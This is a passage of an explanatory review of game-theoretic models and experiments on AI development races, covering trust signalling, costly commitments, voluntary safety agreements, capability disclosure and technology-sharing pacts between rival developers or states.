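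The payoffs from the RAND example show how slowing down could make sense for the leader even if the laggard races. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of being first if both race, and an 80% chance if it slows down while the laggard races. Slowing down then lowers its expected payoff by 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. Since a disaster would lower its payoff by 20, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader's own caution reduces the risk of disaster by more than four percentage points. The leader would not need to trust the laggard. But this argument depends on the leader really being ahead and knowing by how much. Roussel and colleagues find that mutual racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level, since a little less caution might then decide who wins.

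## Models of how a promise becomes believable

The two countries in the RAND model choose their pace simultaneously and cannot change each other's expectations beforehand. Real rivals have time to do so. A bare promise may be cheap talk, as Aumann argued, but a rival can learn from acts that would set back an exploitative developer more than a trustworthy one.

### What a signal has to cost

With the earlier payoffs, a developer of either type gets 2 if its rival distrusts it, because both sides then race. If the rival trusts it and holds back, a trustworthy developer also holds back and gets 4, while an exploitative one races and gets 5. Being trusted therefore raises the trustworthy developer's payoff by 2 and the exploitative developer's by 3.

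If the rival will trust any developer that performs some costly act, such as giving up a profitable product, then each type of developer will perform the act if it costs them less than being trusted is worth to them.

| Cost to a trustworthy developer | Cost to an exploitative developer | Who sends the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Only the exploitative one |
| 1 | 4 | Only the trustworthy one |

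If sending the signal lowers each developer's payoff by 1, both types send it and the rival learns nothing. If it lowers each payoff by 2.5, only the exploitative developer sends it, so a rival that still believed the signal would trust only exploitative developers. The exploitative developer has more to gain from sending the signal, so any equal reduction large enough to deter it also deters the trustworthy one. With these payoffs, a useful signal has to lower the trustworthy developer's payoff by less than 2 and the exploitative one's by more than 3.

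A large expense is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness unless it would cost an exploitative developer more than a trustworthy one. It can also be informative when the cost is the same for both, if the trustworthy developer gains more from being trusted. If a trustworthy developer valued mutual restraint at 6 instead of 4, being trusted would be worth 4 to it, and it could set itself apart by accepting a loss of 3.5 that an exploitative developer would refuse.

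### A first step of the right size

Holding back on something small can signal trustworthiness, because an exploitative actor would have to give up a chance to cheat in order to do the same. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and applied the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance at the end of the Cold War. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

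Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a version with these payoffs, shown here in units of about 33 cents.

| Type of player | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploitative | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Two players meet twice, each knowing its own type but not the other's. They choose at the same time, see what the other did, revise their beliefs and choose again. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by α, which sets the stakes of the first round. For AI developers, the first round might be a short delay to one release, and the second a halt to all their most advanced projects.

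Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy, the two rounds have equal stakes, and everyone expects only trustworthy players to hold back in the first. A trustworthy player that holds back expects 1 from the first round and 1.67 from the second, because a trustworthy partner will keep cooperating and an exploitative one will have revealed itself by racing. If it races instead, it expects 1.33 and then only 1, because its partner will conclude that it is exploitative. It therefore does better by holding back, with a total of 2.67 rather than 2.33. An exploitative player expects 0.67 and then 1.67 from holding back, and 1.67 and then 1 from racing, so the totals are reversed. It therefore races, which shows its partner that it is exploitative.

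The stakes have to be right for this to work. If the first round matters only a fifth as much as the second, an exploitative player gives up 0.2 by pretending to be trustworthy and gains 0.67 later, so it pretends. If the first round matters three times as much, even a trustworthy player finds the risk too great. When *t* is the initial level of trust and is below one half, the first step separates the two types if

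2*t* < α < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*).

These limits always leave some room, which is why Kydd could claim that two trustworthy states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the room shrinks quickly as trust falls. At a trust of one third, the stakes of the first step can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2 times those of the second. At 10%, the range is 0.20 to 0.25, and at 1% it is 0.0200 to 0.0204. A developer that deeply distrusts its rival would have to set the stakes of its first step more precisely than anyone can estimate them for AI.

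Kydd's claim also depends on the payoffs. In the table above, being trusted raises either type's payoff from 1 to 3. With the payoffs of 4 and 5 used for the signalling example, the exploitative developer gains more from being trusted. A first step of any size can then separate the types only if trust is already at least 2/7, or about 29%.

High trust creates a different problem. If trust is above one half, a trustworthy player would hold back in the second round even if it had learned nothing from the first. An exploitative player can then cooperate while the stakes are low and cheat when they rise. A developer that has kept several minor safety promises may be trustworthy, or it may be waiting to break a more important one.

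Finally, both players might race in both rounds. That is an equilibrium at every level of trust and every size of first step. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to cooperate. This is a big assumption to make about AI developers, who may well expect each other to race.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Holding back is only one way for a leader to make a promise credible. Fearon (1997) distinguished two others in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders sink costs when they take an expensive step in advance, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, for instance by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning.

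An AI developer would sink a cost by spending $1 billion on a safety laboratory before asking its rival to slow down. It loses the money whether or not it keeps its own promise, and an exploitative developer could spend as much. A developer would tie its hands by signing a contract to pay $10 billion if it released a system that had not passed an agreed test. A developer that intends to run the test expects to pay nothing, while one that intends to skip it expects to pay a lot, which is the difference in cost that the signalling example called for.

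Tying hands can also work without revealing anyone's type. Suppose an exploitative developer agrees to pay a penalty of 2 if it races while its rival holds back. Racing alone is then worth 3 to it instead of 5, which is less than the 4 it still gets from mutual restraint. It now has the payoffs of a trustworthy developer, so its rival no longer needs to know its original type. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, accordingly treats tying hands as commitment and sinking costs as signalling.

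A penalty deters less when violations are likely to go undetected. If the rival or a court would discover one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 4, or four times the gain from breaking the promise, to deter this developer. The penalty should also lapse if the rival races first. Otherwise the developer would have to either let the rival exploit its restraint or incur the penalty for racing in response.

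In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds of cost. The sender pays installment costs in the future whether or not anyone challenges it, as with the cost of maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory. A developer that reserves a fifth of its computing power for safety research for five years takes on an installment cost, but its next chief executive may cancel the plan, so the developer may also need to commit to it by contract. The sender pays reducible costs up front but can recover them by keeping its promise. The $1 billion laboratory would be a better signal if the developer could earn the money back only by testing its systems there, perhaps because customers paid more for tested systems.

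In Quek's experiments, people found expensive signals of all four kinds more credible than free ones. Cheap signals were no more credible than free ones, except when the cost was reducible. A trustworthy developer that chooses the least expensive way to prove itself may therefore seem no more credible to its rival than if it had sent a free signal.

### Safety agreements that developers can refuse

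*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can bind each other, whereas Fearon's leaders bind themselves. Two developers race through about 100 steps towards a prize of 10,000. In every round, a careful developer pays 1 and completes one step, while a careless one pays nothing and completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Each round, the two also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and they split it if they finish together. A careless developer may suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

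Developers in this model either always take precautions (restraint) or never do (racing). The table gives their average payoffs per round, including the prize, when *s* is 1.5.

| Risk of disaster from racing | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Both prefer to race |
| 50% | 51 | 76.2 | 38.5 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
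| 75% | 51 | 38.1 | 19.3 | 0.6 | Assurance game, threshold 59% |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Assurance game, threshold 17% |

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else at random, rather than assuming that they calculate their best strategy. Without agreements or punishment, the outcome depends on which of three ranges the risk falls in.

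- Below a risk of 1 − 1/*s*, here one third, developers race, and they earn more in total than if they were careful.
- Between that level and 1 − 1/(3*s*), here about 78%, they would earn more if everyone held back, but they race.
- Above that level, they hold back without any help.

The middle region contains both kinds of game. When *s* is 1.5, it is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about two thirds. Above that, it is an assurance game in which racing is still the risk-dominant choice. With more developers, the third region disappears, so even a very high risk is no longer enough to make them careful.

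One remedy is to punish every careless developer. In the model, punishment slows its target, and a rival that does the punishing also loses some speed. If punishment slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, it makes developers careful even at low risks, where they would earn more by racing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. If punishing slows the rival as much as the target, much of the carelessness in the middle region remains. A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing only when the risk is high, but it would have to know the risk before the technology exists.

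The alternative is to let developers decide whether to sign. Before the race, each one says whether it is willing to commit to safety, and the agreement takes effect only if both are. Those who refuse may race without punishment. Those who sign and race anyway can lose speed, either at the hands of the developer they cheated or by order of an outside institution. Han and colleagues allow five strategies. A developer can

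- sign, keep the agreement and punish a partner that breaks it;
- sign and keep it, but leave the punishing to others;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse and race;
- refuse and be careful anyway.

A developer that is willing to sign still races if its partner refuses, and this condition provides much of its protection. At a risk of 50%, a developer that holds back against a racing rival gets 0.6, but if a would-be signer's partner refuses, both race and each gets 38.5. Being willing to sign is therefore safe against a rival that openly refuses. Two signers who keep their word get 51 each, less any cost of making the agreement. The only remaining danger is a rival that signs and then cheats, which the punishment is meant to address.

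In the simulations, developers who race without signing dominate when the risk is low. Signers who keep their word and punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the middle region, and developers who are careful without signing dominate at higher risks. Compared with unconditional punishment, voluntary agreements reduce carelessness in the middle region and avoid over-regulation at low risks. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing. Some cheats survive when punishing greatly harms the punisher, so Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation instead.

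This result is encouraging, but it uses "desirable" in a narrow sense. Social welfare in the model is what the developers earn, and in a disaster the careless developer loses its own earnings and nobody else is hurt. Racing at a 30% risk of disaster can therefore count as good for society. If each disaster harmed the public as much as it harmed the developer, racing would be better for society only when the risk was below about 17%. For the disasters people fear most from advanced AI, the limit and the danger of over-regulation would both be far lower.

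Han and colleagues describe punishing violations once they are discovered, but their model also lacks a parameter for the chance that a violation goes undetected. A simple extension suggests that this omission matters. At a risk of 50%, an undetected cheat earns 76.2 against an honest signer, compared with 51 for keeping the agreement. If an institution cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 as soon as it detects the violation, cheating becomes the worse choice only if the institution catches more than about a third of cheats at the very start. Late detection may achieve nothing. A cheat that goes unnoticed for 50 rounds has completed 75 of its 100 steps. At the reduced speed, it finishes the other 25 in the next 50 rounds and ties with its honest rival. If detection takes any longer, the cheat wins despite the punishment.

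### How signals get their meaning and lose it

Han and colleagues assume that everyone understands what signing means. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, asks how an act comes to mean anything in the first place. She counts anything that others can observe about a company and learn from as a signal, intended or not. This includes test results, press releases, product delays, and silence on a subject that competitors discuss.

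Her basic model has a sender and a receiver. The sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and chooses one of two messages. The receiver sees only the message and guesses how the coin landed. Both gain when the guess is right. At first the messages mean nothing, but if a message happens to work once, both players have a reason to use it the same way again. They can settle on a shared use by reasoning or by copying whatever succeeds. A message comes to mean heads because senders use it when the coin lands heads and receivers guess heads when they see it.

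Rosenstock then adds costs and conflicting motives, which make a signal's meaning less reliable. An AI company may gain by appearing careful when it is not. Its statement of ethical principles may honestly describe what its writers intend, yet be useless for predicting the company's behaviour, because nothing in the company or its market forces it to follow those principles. Rivals should therefore look for signals that are hard to fake. For example, a gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle cannot leap that high. Bright colours are a less reliable signal, because some harmless frogs have evolved the same colours that poisonous frogs use to warn predators.

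Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy, and every trustworthy rival would pass some public safety test. If 20% of exploitative rivals could fake a pass, a pass would raise that probability to 83%. If half could, a pass would raise it to two thirds, which just meets the threshold in the original assurance game. If more than half could, a pass would not justify restraint by itself.

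Rosenstock sees high cost and resistance to faking as two ways of looking at the same thing. She draws on a model that she and Cailin O'Connor published in 2018, in which players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can apologise after cheating. Cooperation evolved if apologies were costly or hard to fake, and more of one could make up for less of the other. Players also had to meet the same partners often enough, and some had to be willing to accept an apology at the risk of being cheated again.

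Rosenstock gives several reasons why misleading signals persist, even though receivers might be expected to learn to ignore them. Cheating survives as long as it is rare, because one shopkeeper who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg does not make people doubt every label. Small exaggerations are harder to notice than large ones, especially when the claim is vague. AI developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do, and a company can publish through academic or government channels that people expect to be impartial. It can also mislead without saying anything untrue, for example by reporting the tests on which its product did well and leaving out related ones on which it did badly.

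A reward can ruin a reliable signal. British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. If rivals or regulators come to reward a particular safety score, developers will learn to raise the score, and it will become a worse measure of safety. This is a problem for any agreement that ties restraint to one fixed test.

Rosenstock offers a framework rather than a solved model of an AI race, so she cannot say how much trust any of these signals would earn. She doubts that credible commitments are the best basis for trust, since everyone would like the benefits of making a promise without having to keep it. She would rather have companies judge each other on broader evidence of trustworthiness, including how they ordinarily do business.

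### Rivals who misread

In Kydd's model, players draw the right conclusion from what they see. Yoder and Haynes tested whether people do this, using 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. In each game, participants knew their own type, the payoffs and the exact chance (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that their partner was trustworthy. The stakes of the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second. Between rounds, participants saw their partner's move and earned 50 cents if they correctly guessed the partner's type.

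The signals worked in the direction Kydd had predicted. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and players trusted their partners more after an expensive signal than after a cheap one. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often when the first step was medium-sized.

But they cooperated much less than the theory implies. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two trustworthy players should always have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate for any size of first step was just over 40%. With high initial trust, the most favourable combination reached only 54%. With low trust and intermediate stakes, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate.

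Some players seem to have assumed the worst about their partners. Yoder and Haynes looked at trustworthy players in situations where holding back first would have been the better choice, given how the other participants actually behaved. Those who raced anyway were also worse at judging their partners. They raised their trust by 0.19 on average after seeing a partner cooperate, compared with 0.25 among those who had held back, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers may be more rational than students. But the students saw each move perfectly and knew the odds, advantages that no AI developer has.

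Misreading undermines Kydd's claim that reassurance is possible at any level of trust. If a quarter of trustworthy players ignore a partner's first step and race in the second round, then with the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, no first step separates trustworthy from exploitative players when trust is below about 8%. If 40% ignore it, the limit rises to about 17%. Misreading hurts an honest sender more because it holds back in the second round and its partner exploits it. An exploitative sender would race anyway, so it loses only its chance to cheat.

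In Han and colleagues' model, the dangerous mistake is to take an honest signer for a cheat. The standard punishment cuts the target's speed by 1, which would stop a careful developer completely. Its partner would then win the whole prize instead of half, and so would have a reason to treat it as a cheat even when it had kept its promise. This is a strong argument for leaving the judgement to an outside institution. The risk of punishing an honest developer also limits how far a severe penalty can make up for weak detection, since a heavier penalty makes each such mistake more damaging.

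In the model, signers race against any developer that refuses to sign, even one that is careful anyway. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which willing signers stay careful when a partner refuses, and found similar levels of safety. Real companies or states may have legal or political reasons not to sign, so treating every refusal as a plan to race could start a race that nobody intended.

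In Rosenstock's framework, a signal's meaning depends on the receiver as much as on the sender, so misreading is less surprising. If a government delays an AI project for safety reasons, its rival may take the delay for technical trouble or a cover for secret work. Rosenstock cites research in which communities got closer to the truth by using a variety of methods, and the same reasoning supports using several different signals rather than one. Suppose a rival starts with 20% trust in a developer, and half of all exploitative developers could fake any given signal. One signal raises the rival's trust to 33%, two raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 67%. The signals have to be independent, because three reports that all rely on the developer's own account may persuade the rival no more than one would.

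## Models of what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities

A rival that reads a developer's signals correctly learns what the developer intends to do. It may also learn what the developer can do, through product releases, published research or espionage. This knowledge may make a race safer, since a country that overestimates its rival takes needless risks, but it may also make the race more dangerous if a country discovers that its rival is closer than it thought.

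### Why ignorance can be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses any level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

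A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it does not mind who wins.

With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e), so weak teams take the most risk.
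- If both capabilities are public and differ by Δ, the stronger team chooses Δ/e and wins.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The formula for public capabilities comes from the weaker team's choice. If the leader's safety is s, the weaker team can catch up only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

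These formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Highest capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew their own resources but did not know how hard the problem was.

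It is less clear whether learning the rival's capability also helps. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, but when capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the teams are close, however strong they are. If capabilities range widely, two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close, so making capabilities public increases the danger. If the range is narrow, weak teams are common and making capabilities public can reduce the danger.

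### When a small lead decides less

A team in this model that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this unrealistic, because research involves luck. They studied two states with the same choice between safety and performance, the same shared disaster and the same three cases of unknown, private and public capabilities. But the state with the higher performance (capability minus safety) now wins only with probability

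1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race. Suppose two states are level and one of them gives up a tenth of full safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 62% if m is 5, and to 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

Two states that know they are level show why decisiveness is dangerous. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning is worth e × s more to it than losing, where s is the safety level both have chosen. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the state wins, which happens half the time. The gain and the loss balance when

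s = 2 / (m × e).

At an enmity of 0.9, both states take full precautions if m is below about 2.2. If m is 5, they choose a safety level of 0.44, and the risk of disaster is 56%. If m is 10, they choose 0.22, and the risk is 78%.

If the states are not equally capable, the equations have no simple solution, but one can solve them numerically. These are the risks of disaster at an enmity of 0.9 when both states' capabilities are public.

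| Leader's advantage in capability | Decisiveness of 5 | Decisiveness of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

A state can gain an advantage of at most 1 by abandoning every precaution. When one state already leads by that much, it is safe enough to be careful, and the laggard has little to gain from recklessness. Disclosure therefore makes states more cautious if they learn that they are far apart. If they learn that they are close, they have the most to gain from cutting corners, and each knows that the other is in the same position.

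The table also shows why Emery-Xu and colleagues say that more decisive races are only "weakly" more dangerous, and only under most parameter values. At an advantage of 1, the risk is slightly higher in the less decisive race, because a careless laggard still wins 16% of the time, compared with 10% in the more decisive one. They prove that the average risk over all possible capabilities rises with decisiveness when capabilities are unknown or private, unless that risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that the average risk is higher when a lead guarantees victory than when it has no effect on who wins.

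They also compared private with public capabilities, using an enmity of 0.9 and a highest capability of 1.44. Disclosure reduced the average risk when m was below about 6 and increased it above that. But in the limit of large m, where the better performer always wins, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of 49% whether capabilities are private or public. With these values, disclosure therefore does most harm in races that the better performer is likely but not certain to win.

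It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the model, suggested that the race would be more decisive if developers could reach their goal by running known algorithms on more computers, and less decisive if they still had to find the right algorithm. A race may also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they became more secretive and more willing to take risks.

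### What the Cold War examples show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several historical races. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead. It hurried its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals, who could not see its progress, did not race to match it.

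Soviet secrecy about missiles sped up the arms race with the United States. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its true capabilities.

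The missile case fits the model less well than the others. Khrushchev was bluffing, which states in the model cannot do. The model also predicts that a state that knows it is far behind will compete less, but the Americans believed they were far behind and competed harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of proof behind Khrushchev's claims.

Even a laggard that knows how far behind it is may not give up. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

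The losing state's systems may also be dangerous. If each state's precautions affect the risk no matter who wins, each state suffers only part of the harm its carelessness causes, so it takes fewer precautions. Recklessness by the state that is behind also matters more, because it can cause a disaster even if that state loses.

### Paying a laggard in knowledge

The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose once and cannot make agreements. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race. They called the prize "transformative AI", meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation.

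In each period of the model, each of two states can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery. Any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one will. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too, especially to a state that has them to itself. Research also occasionally causes accidents, which harm both states.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader shares nothing if the new discovery turns out to be transformative AI. If the leader otherwise fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends for good and both go back to racing.

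The laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both have fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. Only the laggard holds back, since the leader keeps working towards the breakthrough.

The pact is self-enforcing because sharing technology keeps the laggard able to race. If the leader paid in money instead, the gap would grow with every discovery. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to race, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier, and the agreement could fail from the start. A single large payment would not work either, because the laggard could take the money and race. Regular payments of money do work for some parameter values in the model where sharing technology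 does not.

The size of the gap matters differently to each side. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The table adds the laggard's chance of winning an open race, which can be calculated from these numbers.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Who would break the pact? |
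|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | The laggard |
| 2 | 24% | Neither |
| 3 | 17% | The leader |

When the gap is 1, the laggard won't give up its chance of winning because that chance is too good, and when the gap is 3 or more, the leader stops sharing because it has too little to fear. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

It does not always occur. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a pact or gives up without one. If they are worth a great deal, no gap allows a pact, because the leader would rather stop sharing at any gap wide enough for the laggard to accept. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the example, the pact failed at every gap because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share, although the laggard was willing to sign. A larger difference between winning and losing can make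 a pact possible here because it gives the leader a stronger reason to avoid a race, whereas in the RAND model it pushed two equal countries towards a prisoner's dilemma.

Nobody can count AI discoveries as neatly as in this model, so two governments could not tell whether their gap was 2 or 3. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date. A harder problem is that the laggard has to let its rival reach transformative AI first. The game ends at that point, so the laggard can no longer punish the leader for anything it does next. A state that expected a victorious rival to subjugate it would accept such terms only if it were far behind.

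The pact resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained a right to take part in exchanges of civilian nuclear technology. The first US and Soviet drafts contained only the ban. The two countries added the exchange after other governments objected, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

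It is uncertain how much of this is due to the exchange. Many states also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade. Some studies also find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge these findings but argue that many governments would not have signed without the promise of technology.

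### Learning what a rival can do and whether it keeps its word

Emery-Xu and colleagues study information about capability, meaning how far a rival has got and how quickly it could advance. A party to an agreement also needs information about compliance, meaning whether its rival is keeping its promises. In a game played once, such information hardly matters, because nobody can respond to a violation. Stafford and Trager point out that in a longer game it can make everyone better off, because states can base their own restraint on what the other side has done.

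The two kinds of information can work against each other. Suppose two states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model agree to take full precautions, with enmity at 0.9, decisiveness at 10 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44. If one state secretly cut its safety by the amount that benefits it most, it would gain the following, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0:

| The state's own capability | What it knows about its rival | Gain from cheating |
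|---|---|---|
| Average | Nothing | 0.006 |
| Average | The two are level | 0.17 |
| Lowest possible | Nothing | 0.10 |
| Lowest possible | The rival is ahead by 1 | 0.01 |

An average state that knows nothing about its rival has almost no reason to cheat. An inspection that confirms the rival is complying reassures the state, but if it also reveals that the two are equally capable, it gives the state a reason to cheat by making the gain from cheating about 30 times larger.

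Better detection could make up for this, but it would have to be much better. Suppose that a state caught cheating in time gains nothing from its head start, and that both states then race without restraint. States that know they are level would have to catch at least 28% of violations to remove the gain from cheating, while about 2% would be enough for an average state that does not know its rival's capability. Close rivals would therefore do better with an inspector who reports only whether each side has kept the agreement. If the agreement required a safety test before every release, the inspector could confirm that a developer had passed, without publishing the score or describing the system.

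A weak state that knows nothing about its rival may hope that the rival is weak too and that a gamble will pay off. Evidence that it is far behind removes most of the temptation to gamble. But if an inspector revealed only large gaps, both sides would take silence to mean that they were close. The states would have to decide what the inspector may reveal before they knew which choice would suit them.

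Stafford and Trager's pact can work with very little information about capability. In one version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader promises to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. The laggard sees only whether the delivery arrives. This can sustain the pact under some conditions, but the pact collapses if the leader has bad luck and runs out of discoveries to share, because the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. In another version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The pact can survive this, for instance if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely, because secret research is then expensive and an accident would expose it.

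Evidence that a developer is complying with an agreement often also reveals its capabilities. Stafford and Trager expect large-scale cheating to show up in hiring and in purchases of resources, but a record of a developer's staff and computers also shows how capable it is. Withholding such records has a drawback too. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust, which makes it harder to reach an agreement.

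## Experiments in which people and language models play a race

A rational player holds back if its confidence that its rival will hold back is above the belief threshold. Economists have tested whether people do the same by paying volunteers to play assurance games. The players know all the payoffs, so their only uncertainty is what the others will choose.

### Does the belief threshold predict what people do?

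Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, gave students at Brown University 16 assurance games to play side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner in each round. Mutual restraint always earned 90 points and mutual racing 60, while the other two payoffs varied by game. These are the results for six of the games.

| Race alone (T) | Hold back alone (S) | Belief threshold | Held back in round 1 | Held back in round 15 |
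|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

In these games, students held back less often when the threshold was higher, and the differences between thresholds grew with experience. At a threshold of 67%, the same as in the two-developer example, 44% of students held back at first, which was too few to make restraint worthwhile. Students who noticed this had a reason to switch to racing, and each switch gave the others less reason to hold back. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same link between threshold and restraint in data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants.

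The threshold does not fully explain the students' choices. In one game it was 80%, yet half the students held back in the last round, perhaps because holding back alone still earned them 40 points. Across all 16 games, lowering the payoff for holding back alone by one point reduced restraint in the last round almost twice as much as raising the payoff for racing alone by one point. This fits Jervis's view that the harm from being exploited matters most.

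Groups with identical payoffs could also reach opposite outcomes. In a game with a threshold of 43%, restraint rose above 90% in one group of students and fell below 20% in another.

Students held back much more when they played only one game at a time. At a threshold of 62%, restraint rose to high levels with experience among these students, but fell to 20% among those playing 16 games at once. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the 16 games were harder to think about by making the single game more complicated, but restraint stayed high. The threshold is therefore more useful for judging which of two situations is more dangerous than for predicting how many players will hold back in either.

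### When the least careful member decides

In a weakest-link game, a group does only as well as its least careful member. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played such a game. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which can represent a level of precaution. With the payoffs that Blume and Ortmann (2007) reused in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, everyone earns $1.30 if all pick 7 and $0.70 if all pick 1. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns only $0.10.

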